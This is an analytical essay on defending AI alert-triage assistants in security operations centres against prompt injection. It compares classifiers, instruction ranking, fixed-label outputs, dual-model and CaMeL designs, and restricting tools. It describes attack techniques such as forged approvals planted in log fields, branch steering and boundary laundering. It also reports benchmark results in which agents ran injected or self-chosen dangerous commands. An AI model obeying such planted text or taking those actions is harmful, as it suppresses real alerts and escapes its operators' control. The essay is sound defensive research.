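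Attackers are also moving away from stock phrases. In iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Zico Kolter of Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, warns of long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. Such passages would be hard to list in advance, and security logs already contain plenty of legitimate text that looks like code.

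A guardrail classifier is a separate detector that scans text for prompt injection and can catch wording that isn't on any list. A simple version asks a second language model whether the text contains an attack and accepts only yes or no. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes how Microsoft uses a detector called Prompt Shields alongside spotlighting. Anthropic uses what it calls probes in many of its products to inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

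For the payroll alert, the classifier would scan the four free-text fields. If it flagged the user agent, the software could delete the field, but sending the alert to a human would make more sense, since an attempted injection is good evidence of an attack. Attackers could then fill the analysts' queue by sending many requests that trigger the classifier.

How much a classifier helps varies a lot. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, an attacker broke Claude Opus 5 in 13 of 40 scenarios without probes and 4 of 40 with them. For Claude Mythos 5, the probes reduced successful attempts only from 0.45% to 0.41%. Anthropic's original safeguards for Claude Opus 4.5 in the browser lowered the attack success rate from 8.0% to 7.6%, and its improved ones lowered it to 1.4%. A forged approval may be especially hard for a classifier to catch, because it can look like an ordinary administrative note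 with no instruction in it.

### Training the model to rank instructions

Developers can also train the model to rank instructions by source. The operator's instructions come first, then the user's, and instructions in outside material have no authority. The payroll alert's prompt would stay the same, but the model would be less likely to follow the instruction in the user agent field.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company built for this kind of training. OpenAI trains GPT-Red alongside a varied group of defending models, and GPT-Red gets better at finding injections that work while the defenders get better at resisting them (The Hacker News, 2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI credits this training for GPT-5.6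 Sol's results on direct injection, where the user writes the hostile instruction. The model failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5, released four months earlier.

The method has also improved resistance to indirect injection. On OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor.

But a forged approval can be a false statement rather than an instruction, like the one in the payroll alert's user agent. A model could follow its operator's instructions perfectly and still accept that statement as true. The model also can't disregard everything it reads about approvals, because genuine ones are a good reason to close an alert. It has to work out who could have written each statement. Training a model to ignore outside instructions doesn't necessarily teach it to do this.

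### Restricting the output to fixed labels

Software can also check the assistant's answer before using it. Hamsen and colleagues recommend treating a model's output as untrusted. In their sample workflow, Claude reads the title of a code change and picks one of three categories, and a script stops with an error if the answer is not one of the three.

A triage assistant could similarly be limited to answering "benign", "suspicious" or "malicious". This would block LevelBlue's false-workstation attack, because the assistant would no longer write a summary. However, "benign" has to be one of the allowed answers, so an attacker who only wants the alert closed can still succeed.

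Every part of the format also has to be fixed. Datadog's issue workflow expected four lines with set names, but one of them was a free-text explanation that went into a Slack message. One of the two malicious issues contained an instruction for Claude to put its story there.

### Test results from 2026

Much of the recent evidence on resistance comes from Gray Swan's competitions, in which people try to hijack AI agents. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one in which 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models and also had to hide the attack from the user. Every model failed at least some of the time. The paper has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as well as from British and American government institutes, so it isn't fully independent of the companies whose models it assesses.

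Gray Swan and its partners then collected attacks on 28 new scenarios and selected 1,130 that worked well across models. Anthropic used this set for Opus 5, while OpenAI used a larger set of 1,810 for Astra. Gray Swan now publishes results for many models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. The table gives some of the main results.

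| Test | Model | Attempts | Could the attacker adapt? | Successful attacks | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | Claude Opus 5, no added safeguards | 15 | No | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | No | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | GPT-6 Astra, safeguards on | 15 | No | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | No | 27.0% | OpenAI |
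| Gray Swan's tracker | Gemini 4 Argon | 15 | No | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Gray Swan's tracker | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 15 | No | 94.3% | iAfrica |
| Coding | Claude Opus 5, with thinking | 200 per scenario | Yes, but against earlier models | 13 of 40 scenarios; 4 with probes | Anthropic |
| Operating a computer | Claude Opus 5, with thinking | 200 per scenario | Yes | 1 of 14 scenarios; 1 with probes | Anthropic |
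| Browsing | Claude Opus 5, with thinking | 10 per scenario | Yes, as Anthropic describes it | 11 of 129 scenarios; none with full safeguards | Anthropic |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% on one set and 27.0% on the other, so the 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 8.5% for Astra aren't directly comparable. The range is still wide enough that a SOC running a weak open model would face a very different risk from one using a leading commercial model.

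Attacks also succeed much more often when the attacker can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Someone probing the payroll site can put a differently worded note in every request, so the rates for many attempts matter more to a SOC.

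It can't calculate those rates from the figure for a single attempt, though. In the coding test, 0.56% of all attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker with 200 attempts would break a scenario with probability

1 − (1 − 0.0056)²⁰⁰ ≈ 67%.

The attacker succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios, or about 33%, with an average of more than three successes in each of those 13. A SOC can't tell from the overall rate whether its own assistant resembles the scenarios where the attacker failed or the ones where it succeeded repeatedly.

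Resistance also varies between settings. Claude Mythos 5 failed 2.6% of the time within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's fixed attacks, but without safeguards, attackers succeeded against it in 71 of 129 browsing scenarios within ten attempts. These results may not hold for an assistant that reads log fields.

Even so, the improvement is large. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, attackers with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its screen without safeguards. In a similar test with the same number of attempts, attackers broke Opus 5 in one of 14 scenarios. The attackers may have differed between the tests, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole drop.

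The larger problem for triage is that Gray Swan's scenarios test for harmful actions, such as stealing data, deleting it or making unauthorised payments. A model may notice that such an action is out of place in its task, whereas calling an alert benign is a normal part of triage. Opus 5's perfect browsing result also relied partly on a second classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. That classifier would have nothing to block if an assistant that only writes verdicts wrongly called an alert benign. A SOC needs to know the suppression rate, the share of malicious events that the assistant labels benign after an injection, and only tests on security data can measure it.

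Some security companies report much worse results than the developers do. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Simon Segal, 2026), produced for the company Alice, tested eight leading models on 147 adversarial workplace scenarios, and every frontier model failed most of them. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider. It also claims to be the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which is hard to reconcile with the 2.5% listed for that model on Gray Swan's tracker. These companies sell AI security services, so they have an interest in alarming results, as developers do in reassuring ones.

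### Attackers who adapt

A fixed collection of attacks tests a model only against existing attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and write new ones to defeat it. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences on two types of agent, using attacks designed against each defence. These attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time in every case, more often than the original attacks had succeeded without any defence.

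In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) similarly used stronger adaptive attacks to get past defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that make a model break its safety rules). Anthropic cites this work in the Opus 5 card and agrees that fixed collections of attacks can give "a false sense of security".

Anthropic says its adaptive tests deliberately favour the attacker, who can practise on the test scenarios and make many attempts. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent and risks detection with each attempt. But the tests may also understate the risk, because the coding attacker practised on earlier models before facing Opus 5. When Anthropic published the card, it was still setting up a bug bounty in which outsiders would attack the new model directly.

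The reply is only partly convincing for a SOC. An outside attacker normally can't see the assistant's verdicts, which makes it harder to learn from failed attempts. But many SOCs in the SANS survey ran a vendor's AI product unmodified, so an attacker who bought the same product could practise on it privately. Repeated attempts would increase the chance of detection only if the SOC connected them. An assistant that judges each alert separately might dismiss the alert from a successful attempt without considering the earlier failures.

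OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company keeps searching for weaknesses in its browser agent with an automated attacker, so that it can patch them before criminals use them. But OpenAI acknowledged in the same month that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

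*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may contain the same attack many times over, so its size is a poor measure of how much the model has learned. A SOC that relies on trained resistance would need to retest its assistant after each model update, using attacks written for the SOC's own log fields.

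## The case for a separate reader that returns only fixed-form answers

Withholding the attacker's text also hides the evidence in the URL from the assistant, while giving full access lets that text influence the verdict. A middle option is to split the work between two models. One reads the attacker's text and answers set questions about it. The other sees only those answers and the structured fields, and decides what to do with the alert.

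Supporters of this design agree that some model has to read the evidence. They expect attackers to hijack that model occasionally through prompt injection, so they limit what it can pass on.

### How the parts fit together

For the payroll alert, a planner model first receives the eight structured fields and the SOC's standing instructions. The rule number shows that the alert concerns a database command in a web address, so the planner's questions include whether the URL really contains one. Software sends these questions and the four free-text fields to the separate reader, which has no tools and so can't search the SIEM, disable an account or write to the case file. The reader must answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no, and ordinary code rejects any answer that doesn't fit. The planner then reaches a verdict from the accepted answers and the structured fields.

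The planner writes its questions before the reader opens any of the attacker's text, so the text can't influence what the planner asks.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes a working version of this design for agents that browse the web. The main agent picks a masked part of the page, such as a customer review, and writes a question about it in plain English. It also declares the type of answer it wants: true or false, a number, a date or an item from a list. A separate copy of Claude reads the passage, and software forwards its answer, without its reasoning, only if the answer has the right type.

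Restricting an assistant to fixed labels, as in the "constrained" defence that Pandey and Bhujang tested, is similar to using a separate reader but protects less, because the model that chooses the label has read the attacker's text. A separate reader only answers questions about the text, and another model, which hasn't read that text, weighs the answers against the rest of the alert.

### From two models to CaMeL

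The design goes back to a blog post by Willison (2023), the software developer who named prompt injection. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* proposes a privileged model that has tools and takes instructions from the user, and a quarantined model that has no tools and reads untrusted text. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them. By default, the privileged model receives only a variable name in place of the text, much like the opaque tokens described earlier.

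Willison allowed one exception, for when the quarantined model sorts text into fixed categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of those categories and pass it to the privileged model. Triage depends on this exception, because a privileged model that received only a variable name would have no information about the URL. Willison called his solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and because one mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model would undo the protection.

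"Defeating Prompt Injections by Design" (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, identifies another weakness. Willison (2025) explains it using the paper's example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans the steps without reading the notes, but the quarantined model has to find the address in them. An attacker who can write in the notes may get the quarantined model to return a different address. The assistant then follows the plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

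In DeepMind's system, CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Bob's address came from the notes, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted and applies a policy before sending anything. The policy might allow known recipients and require the user's approval for others. Tags called capabilities record each value's origin and who may read it. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the two models protect the sequence of actions, while the capabilities protect the data those actions use.

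*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the first of these protections control-flow integrity. The agent can follow only a plan that depends on trusted information, such as the user's request. Untrusted data can't add a branch to the plan, but it can affect which existing branch the agent takes, which the paper calls branch steering.

This guarantee is strong for an email assistant, because a plan to send Bob a document has no branch that deletes the inbox. It is much weaker for triage, because any useful plan for the payroll alert includes a branch that closes it, perhaps if the URL is harmless. An attacker can reach that branch by causing a false answer, without adding a new action. Withholding the text guarantees that it has no effect on the verdict, which no design that uses the reader's answers can guarantee.

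### Restricting the types of data

Strict separation also leaves the deciding model with too little information for many tasks. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) therefore let the reader return one or more values of four types: whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and items from a list that the designer has checked in advance. None of these can hold a sentence written by the attacker.

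They built three agents with and without this restriction.

| Agent | Successful attacks, undefended | Successful attacks, restricted | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Calendar scheduling | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Bug fixing | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

The restriction did not reduce the agent's success in shopping and scheduling, where a few values cover what it needs. The scheduling agent, for example, needs the other person's suggested times, which fit in a list of one-hour slots. Bug reports are harder to reduce to a form. The reader had to return a bug category, the likely size of the fix, and the relevant files and line numbers, a form that took considerable testing to design. With it, the agent succeeded about a third less often. Jacob and colleagues attribute the drop to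 the importance of ordinary prose in the reports.

Fixed-form answers probably suit alert triage less well than scheduling but better than bug fixing. Many alerts can be triaged by answering the same few questions, but an unusual one may depend on a detail those questions don't cover.

The zeros in the table also don't cover every kind of attack. For the bug-fixing agent, an attack counted as successful if the agent created a file that the attacker asked for, which was outside its task. Jacob and colleagues say their method doesn't stop an attacker from deceiving the reader into returning misleading values.

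The shopping agent had some protection against this. Its reader scored each customer review from 0 to 10 for relevance and for how strongly it supported the product, and the agent used the median of each score. One hostile review can't move a median far if the other reviews are honest. The payroll alert has no majority of honest text, because the attacker wrote three of its four free-text fields and may have influenced the fourth.

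### Five questions about the payroll alert

Suppose the planner asks the reader five yes-or-no questions.

| Question | Correct answer | Answer that helps the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Does the URL contain a database command? | Yes | No |
| Does the user agent contain anything besides a browser name and version? | Yes | No |
| Does any text from outside claim that the event is approved? | Yes | No |
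| Is the attempted username a common administrator name? | Yes | No |
| Does the earlier note say that someone confirmed the source was harmless? | No | Yes |

The last answer is no because the note says only that the activity "looked like a routine scan".

Each question has two possible answers, so the reader can return

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2⁵ = 32

different sets of answers. A bit is the amount of information in one yes-or-no choice, so the reader passes at most log₂ 32 = 5 bits to the deciding model. The attacker can write a thousand words in the user agent, and the deciding model will still receive one of these 32 sets. It can't receive the forged approval, an order to disable an account or a false address to investigate.

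If r(u) is the reader's answers about the free text u, and s is the structured fields, the verdict is g(s, r(u)). This has the same form as the formula for features computed by code, so the SOC can test all 32 sets of answers in the same way to find any that close the alert.

An attacker has more control over a reader's answers than over the result of a code check. Code that checks a URL against known attack signatures will report a match whatever the user agent contains, but the forged approval might cause a reader to answer all five questions wrongly. The SOC should therefore assume that the attacker can choose any of the 32 possible sets of answers while keeping the database command in the URL. If even one set closes the alert, a hijacked reader could suppress it, even though five bits tightly limit what the attacker can communicate.

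Sending each field to the reader in a separate call would help a little, because text in the user agent then couldn't affect the answer about the URL. But the attacker could still put misleading text in the URL itself.

The 5-bit limit also depends on what the software does when the reader fails to answer. If it reports "no answer" as a third possibility for each question, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible sets of answers, or almost 8 bits. It would be safer to record a missing answer as the more suspicious of the two allowed answers. That keeps the limit at 5 bits, and text designed to stop the reader from answering would make the alert look more suspicious.

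Repeated questions also raise the limit. An agent that asks five yes-or-no questions about each of 200 log entries could receive 1,000 bits, enough to encode about 150 characters. The deciding model would have to decode the message before it could do harm, which seems unlikely, but Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists to rule it out. Numeric answers also need a range, because a whole number of any length can carry unlimited information. A score from 0 to 10 carries about 3.5 bits.

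### One free-text field removes the limit

Engineers will be tempted to add a "reason" field so that the deciding model, or an analyst, can understand the reader's answers. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) includes a triage prompt with a similar field. The model must return a summary of at most two sentences, along with a verdict from a list of three, a confidence between 0 and 1 and the identifiers of the relevant events.

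In that system, one model reads the events and gives the verdict. If a SOC used the same form to pass a reader's findings to a deciding model, the summary could contain the forged approval word for word. An ordinary keyboard character carries about 6.6 bits, so a 100-character summary could hold about 657 bits. If the prompt asks for two sentences but no code enforces a length, the summary has no fixed limit. The deciding model would also be reading persuasive text again, which the separate reader was meant to prevent.

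The other fields need checks as well. Code should compare the event identifiers with those in the alert and round the confidence to a few levels. The SOC can still show the reader's explanation to the analyst, marked as unverified, as long as no other model reads it.

An answer can pass every format check and still be wrong. *RuralShield* (2026), which describes a triage system for healthcare providers with few resources, tested a credential alert with and without an attacker's instructions. The model recommended escalation for the ordinary version and deactivating an access key, with a confidence of 0.42, for the version with instructions. Both answers passed the software's format check, and the software sent the second to a human for approval. Each version ran only once, so the difference may be chance, but the format check couldn't show which recommendation was sound.

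### Whether the answers may close an alert

The reader's answers are most useful for clearing false alarms. If rule 40112 fired on a harmless URL, the reader can answer that it contains no database command. An attacker who has put a real command in the URL wants the same answer.

A SOC could avoid the conflict by letting the answers raise the verdict but never lower it. Rank the verdicts from benign through suspicious to malicious, and let g₀(s) be the verdict from structured data alone. The final verdict is then

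max(g₀(s), g(s, r(u))).

A hijacked reader can at worst return the alert to g₀(s), the verdict it would have received if the free text had been withheld. The SOC keeps the protection against suppression that withholding provides and catches some attacks that withholding would miss. Attackers can still cause false alarms, but doing so draws attention to their own requests.

But this rule gives up most of the time a reader could save. Almost all of a SOC's alerts are false alarms that somebody has to close, whereas Peters-Gill and colleagues measured assistants that complete tasks, where a wrong branch is one failure among many. A compromise would let the reader lower a verdict only when a check by code agrees, or only for detection rules whose alerts would do little damage if wrongly closed. The SOC would still trust the reader in some of the cases where an attacker has most to gain.

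### Aurva locks the classification

Aurva, a company that monitors how software and people use data, has put part of this design into production. Mandal's *LLM Security Triage with Deterministic Guardrails* describes a process that runs every four hours for each customer. A model groups the new signals, builds a profile of how the application or user normally behaves, classifies the activity and, for high-priority incidents, writes an explanation.

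The classification must be one of seven values, including malicious intent, misuse, expected behaviour and insufficient evidence. Code then checks whether the evidence supports the classification. "Malicious intent" requires either a chain of events over time or at least one signal typical of an attacker. "Purpose drift", where an application does something outside its usual purpose, requires at least three signals that agree. Once the classification passes, code copies it into the explanation, and the model that writes the explanation can't change it.

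This prevents an explanation from quietly turning a malicious incident into a harmless one, but it doesn't separate the reader from the model that decides. Aurva's evidence includes application names, table names and destination hostnames that attackers can influence, and Mandal accepts that an attacker could steer the grouping, the wording or the choice among the seven labels. He doesn't claim the design prevents prompt injection.

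The evidence rules also guard mainly against false accusations. They are strictest for the two most alarming labels, because Aurva worries that analysts will stop reading reports if too many are false alarms. An attacker trying to suppress an alert wants the label "expected behaviour", for which Mandal describes no comparable evidence requirement. Tsegai and colleagues built a system that instead demands stronger evidence for a dismissal than for an escalation.

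The system is also vulnerable at an earlier step, because the grouping model can mark a set of signals "suppress", which drops it as noise before classification. Locking the classification doesn't protect against this. Mandal gives no accuracy or performance figures, saying Aurva hasn't measured them for long enough, so there is no evidence of how often any of this happens.

### GitHub passes notes between stages

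GitHub's Security Lab also divides triage into stages. Its Taskflow Agent examines alerts from CodeQL, a tool that searches source code for likely vulnerabilities. Separate tasks collect information about an alert, look for common reasons it might be false, write a report and check it. Each task starts with a fresh context. The lab used mostly Claude Sonnet 3.5 and found about 30 real vulnerabilities this way. People reviewed the output before reporting anything.

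The stages pass free text to one another. Each information-gathering task writes notes, software stores them in a database, and the auditing task reads them. The report draws on the same notes. A misleading comment in the source code could therefore enter a note and influence the audit. The gathering tasks generally don't read each other's notes, but GitHub's stated reason is focus rather than security.

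This may be a reasonable risk for GitHub, because most of the projects it scans contain honest mistakes and their authors have no reason to deceive the scanner. In a SOC, though, the text comes from the suspected attacker. A SOC that copied GitHub's stages would get the same gains in reliability but not the protection of a separate reader.

One of the lab's lessons does carry over, which is to use ordinary code for any check it can handle. The model sometimes recorded only some of the events that could trigger a workflow, so the lab moved that check into code and got much more consistent results. A SOC could likewise have code check whether the attempted username exists, and keep the reader for questions that require judgement.

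Peters-Gill and colleagues show how free text can carry an attack from one protected agent to another, which they call boundary laundering. They built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of some job applicants. One agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent never exposed its planner to that instruction, but it put the resulting summary into its request to a third agent, which handled messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the data to an outsider.

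Peters-Gill and colleagues' fix sends trusted instructions and untrusted values through separate channels, and the receiving planner can't read the values. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels. Almost all the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the attacks were fixed and that an adaptive attacker might do better.

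### The cost in completed tasks

In tests, CaMeL stops nearly every attack but also prevents agents from finishing many legitimate tasks. Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with planted injections. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a completion rate of 67%. Later tests by other researchers found lower rates. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. In the banking tests of *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18 of 48 with its policy checks on.

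Both research teams present competing systems in their papers, so they have a reason to emphasise CaMeL's losses. However, Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the original CaMeL paper, found a large loss too. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but it also caused the largest loss of ordinary tasks on four of five models.

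Much of the loss occurs because CaMeL's planner has to write the whole program before any results come back and can't add a step when a result is surprising. An assistant that judges one alert from five answers has little to plan and would probably lose less. An agent that investigates by searching the SIEM would be restricted much more, since each search should depend on what the last one found. None of these tests covered alert triage.

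### New attacks, expense and delay

The most serious objection is that prepared questions only detect what somebody expected. Suppose the payroll site's attacker uses the user agent to hide a new kind of command aimed at the software that stores the logs. The reader could correctly report that the URL contains no database command and that nobody claims approval, but the deciding model would receive no information about the new command.

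A SOC can add a yes-or-no question about whether the text contains anything unusual that the other questions don't cover. This raises the number of possible answer sets from 32 to 64. The planner can also write follow-up questions after each round, as the web agent does.

Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing agent suggests a further option. One model, which hasn't read the bug report, writes three possible repair plans. Another model, which has read it, picks the best and returns only its number. A triage planner could similarly write several explanations of an alert from its structured fields and have the reader choose one, or "none of these". If the reader chose "none of these", the alert would go to a human. These measures make the design more flexible, but they all depend on the reader detecting the new attack and reporting it accurately.

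Using two models also costs more. On 17 tasks in which an agent operated a computer, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) recorded 1.88 times as many tokens with CaMeL as without it. The models' output grew about 35-fold, partly because the planner had to prepare for every screen that might appear. Triage plans should be much shorter. The reader can also be a smaller model, which Willison notes could run on the user's own machine, so the log text never goes to an outside provider. But a small model may be easier to fool, so a SOC that uses one to save money may get more false answers.

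Tallam and Miller estimate that reading ten emails could take a CaMeL system more than ten seconds. In RuralShield's desktop test, each triage request took about six to eight seconds, so a second model call of similar length would roughly double the wait. The extra delay hardly matters for an alert that would otherwise sit in a queue for an hour, but it matters more for an agent that has to query hundreds of log entries.

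Tallam and Miller suggest saving time by putting many items into one request to the reader. This would be risky in a SOC, because a hostile entry could change the reader's answers about all the other entries in the batch. Grouping entries from the same source address would limit the damage if the attacker used only one address.

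## The case for restricting what the assistant can do rather than what it reads

Withholding and the separate reader both try to keep the attacker's text from steering the assistant. Supporters of restricting actions assume that some attacker's text will eventually control what the assistant writes, so they limit the damage this can do. An assistant that can only search logs and write verdicts will produce a wrong verdict if hijacked, but one that can also edit the firewall would let the attacker change the firewall as well.

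IANS Research's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) quotes a warning that, once an agent can both read a security log and change production systems, "every field an outsider can write to becomes a command line". Removing either ability would prevent this, but an assistant that can't change production systems can still read all the evidence, including the database command in the payroll alert's URL.

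Let A be the set of actions that the software allows, and let f(s, u) now stand for whatever the assistant does with an alert, including its verdict. Restricting actions guarantees that

f(s, u) is in A for every u.

Restricting actions gives a weaker guarantee than withholding, which ensured the same result for every u. The attacker may be able to trigger any action in A, so the protection depends on how harmful the worst of those actions is. As with withholding, an engineer can confirm the guarantee by checking code and permissions, without testing the model.

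### Read-only tools, approvals and command checks

Suppose the assistant that handles the payroll alert can search the SIEM, look up who owns a server, disable accounts and edit the firewall's list of trusted addresses. The attacker might use the forged note in the user agent to claim that the source address belongs to an approved scanner that the firewall should trust. If the assistant accepts the claim, it could add the address to the list and let the attacker through the firewall.

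The simplest fix is to give the assistant read-only tools, which here means removing the last two. The restriction has to be set in the permissions of the assistant's account, so that the firewall rejects a change even if the model requests one. Some tools that seem read-only can still send data out. For example, a tool that opens a web address contacts a server that the attacker may own, and a hijacked agent could put internal data in the address.

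If a SOC wants the assistant to make changes, it can have software hold each proposed change until a human approves it. Many SOCs already have software for this. Antipov (2026) points out in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, a Russian opinion piece on AI investigators in SOCs, that long before language models, response platforms ran pre-approved procedures and required permission before blocking anything. The approver needs to know what the affected machine does, because cutting off a payment server has very different consequences from cutting off a laptop. The approval screen should also show the exact change and the original log fields, since the assistant's explanation might repeat the forged note.

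Command checks use ordinary code to compare each proposed command with a policy. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) suggests approving commands that only read data, having a human review commands that change something, and blocking commands that alter access permissions or open a command shell. The code examines only the command, not the text that led to it, so it can stop an attack that nobody has recognised as an injection. But there are many ways to write the same command, and a list of dangerous patterns will miss some of them.

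A safer design replaces the general command tool with a few narrow ones, such as a tool that blocks one address for an hour. An attacker could still try to get the assistant to block a customer or the company's own office, so the code also has to check the address.

Meta's "Rule of Two", published in October 2025, is a test for when an agent needs supervision. It lists three properties: the agent processes untrustworthy input, has access to sensitive systems or private data, and can change things or communicate externally. An agent should have at most two of these in a session. If it needs all three, a human has to approve its actions or some other reliable check has to validate them.

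A triage assistant has the first two properties almost by definition, because it reads attackers' text and searches the company's logs, so under the rule it can advise but not act. Whether closing an alert counts as changing something is less clear. Closing an alert doesn't alter a server, but it removes the alert from the queue, so on a strict reading an assistant that closes alerts by itself already has all three properties.

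Many SOCs restrict their assistants anyway, mostly because they don't trust them enough yet. Help Net Security's *AI SOC vendors are selling a future that production deployments haven't reached* (2026) describes a report by Anton Chuvakin of Google Cloud and Oliver Rochford of Aunoo AI, based on more than 30 vendor briefings, interviews and practitioners' public comments. They found that teams mainly used AI to add context to alerts, summarise investigations and draft reports, while humans kept the authority to decide. Companies have also begun to sell restrictions as products. According to РБК-Украина's *Microsoft готовит защиту от непредсказуемых ботов*, Microsoft's new Guardian Agents monitor other AI agents and can limit their tools or require human confirmation before a critical operation. Guardian Agents are themselves AI agents, so their checks don't offer the same guarantee as withholding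 a permission.

### LogJack tests agents that can run commands

In *LogJack*, Shah, an independent researcher, tested debugging agents on hostile logs when the agents could also run commands. These agents read a company's cloud logs to find out why a service failed, then try to repair it. Any user who can cause an error may be able to write in those logs, because error messages often include the input that triggered them.

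The benchmark has 42 test texts, which Shah stored as real log entries, error reports and build records in Amazon's cloud. Ten are harmless controls, and the other 32 contain an injected command. Six of these commands would run the attacker's code on the machine, and the rest would gain permissions, copy data out, change settings or create new resources. Some texts are openly worded as system overrides. Others imitate company procedure, with invented document numbers, or split the command across several lines.

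Each agent had three tools for reading data and two for running commands. The test software intercepted the commands, so none took effect, and ended the conversation at the first dangerous command. Shah ran each of the 32 attacks five times per model under each of three prompts, for 160 trials per model and prompt. The "active" prompt told the agent that it could investigate and fix problems. The "passive" prompt also told the agent to report its findings without carrying out any fixes. The "encouraged" prompt told it to carry out fixes directly.

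An injected command counted as a success only if the agent's first dangerous command matched it word for word. The table also shows how often each agent issued any dangerous command, whether injected or its own.

| Model | Injected command, active | Any dangerous command, active | Injected command, passive | Dangerous command on harmless controls, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% | 44% |
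| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

The passive prompt is less reliable than removing the tool for running commands, which would have reduced the rate of injected commands to zero for every model. The prompt brought most models close to zero, but Llama still issued the injected command in 30% of trials. Llama had followed the prompt on the harmless controls, where its rate of dangerous commands fell from 44% to zero, so the planted text seems to have overridden an instruction it otherwise obeyed.

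Recognising an attack didn't reliably stop the agents from attempting dangerous actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected the injection in 115 of its 160 active trials and never issued the planted command, but it issued dangerous commands of its own in 31 trials. It issued none in the control trials, which suggests that the hostile text influenced it indirectly. Gemini 2.5 Pro once removed a suspicious web address from an injected command and then tried to run the rest, which would have changed a production setting.

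The result for Claude Opus 4.6 is harder to interpret because it issued dangerous commands slightly more often on harmless logs than on hostile ones. The harmless logs include reports of resolved incidents, which test whether agents will repeat the old repair steps. An agent that repeats them can cause damage without any attacker.

Most models also failed on the most serious attacks. With the active prompt, six of the eight models issued at least one command that would have run the attacker's code. The two Claude models never did. Encouraging the agents to act raised GPT-4o's count from 22 of 30 trials to 28, but lowered Llama's from 29 to 19.

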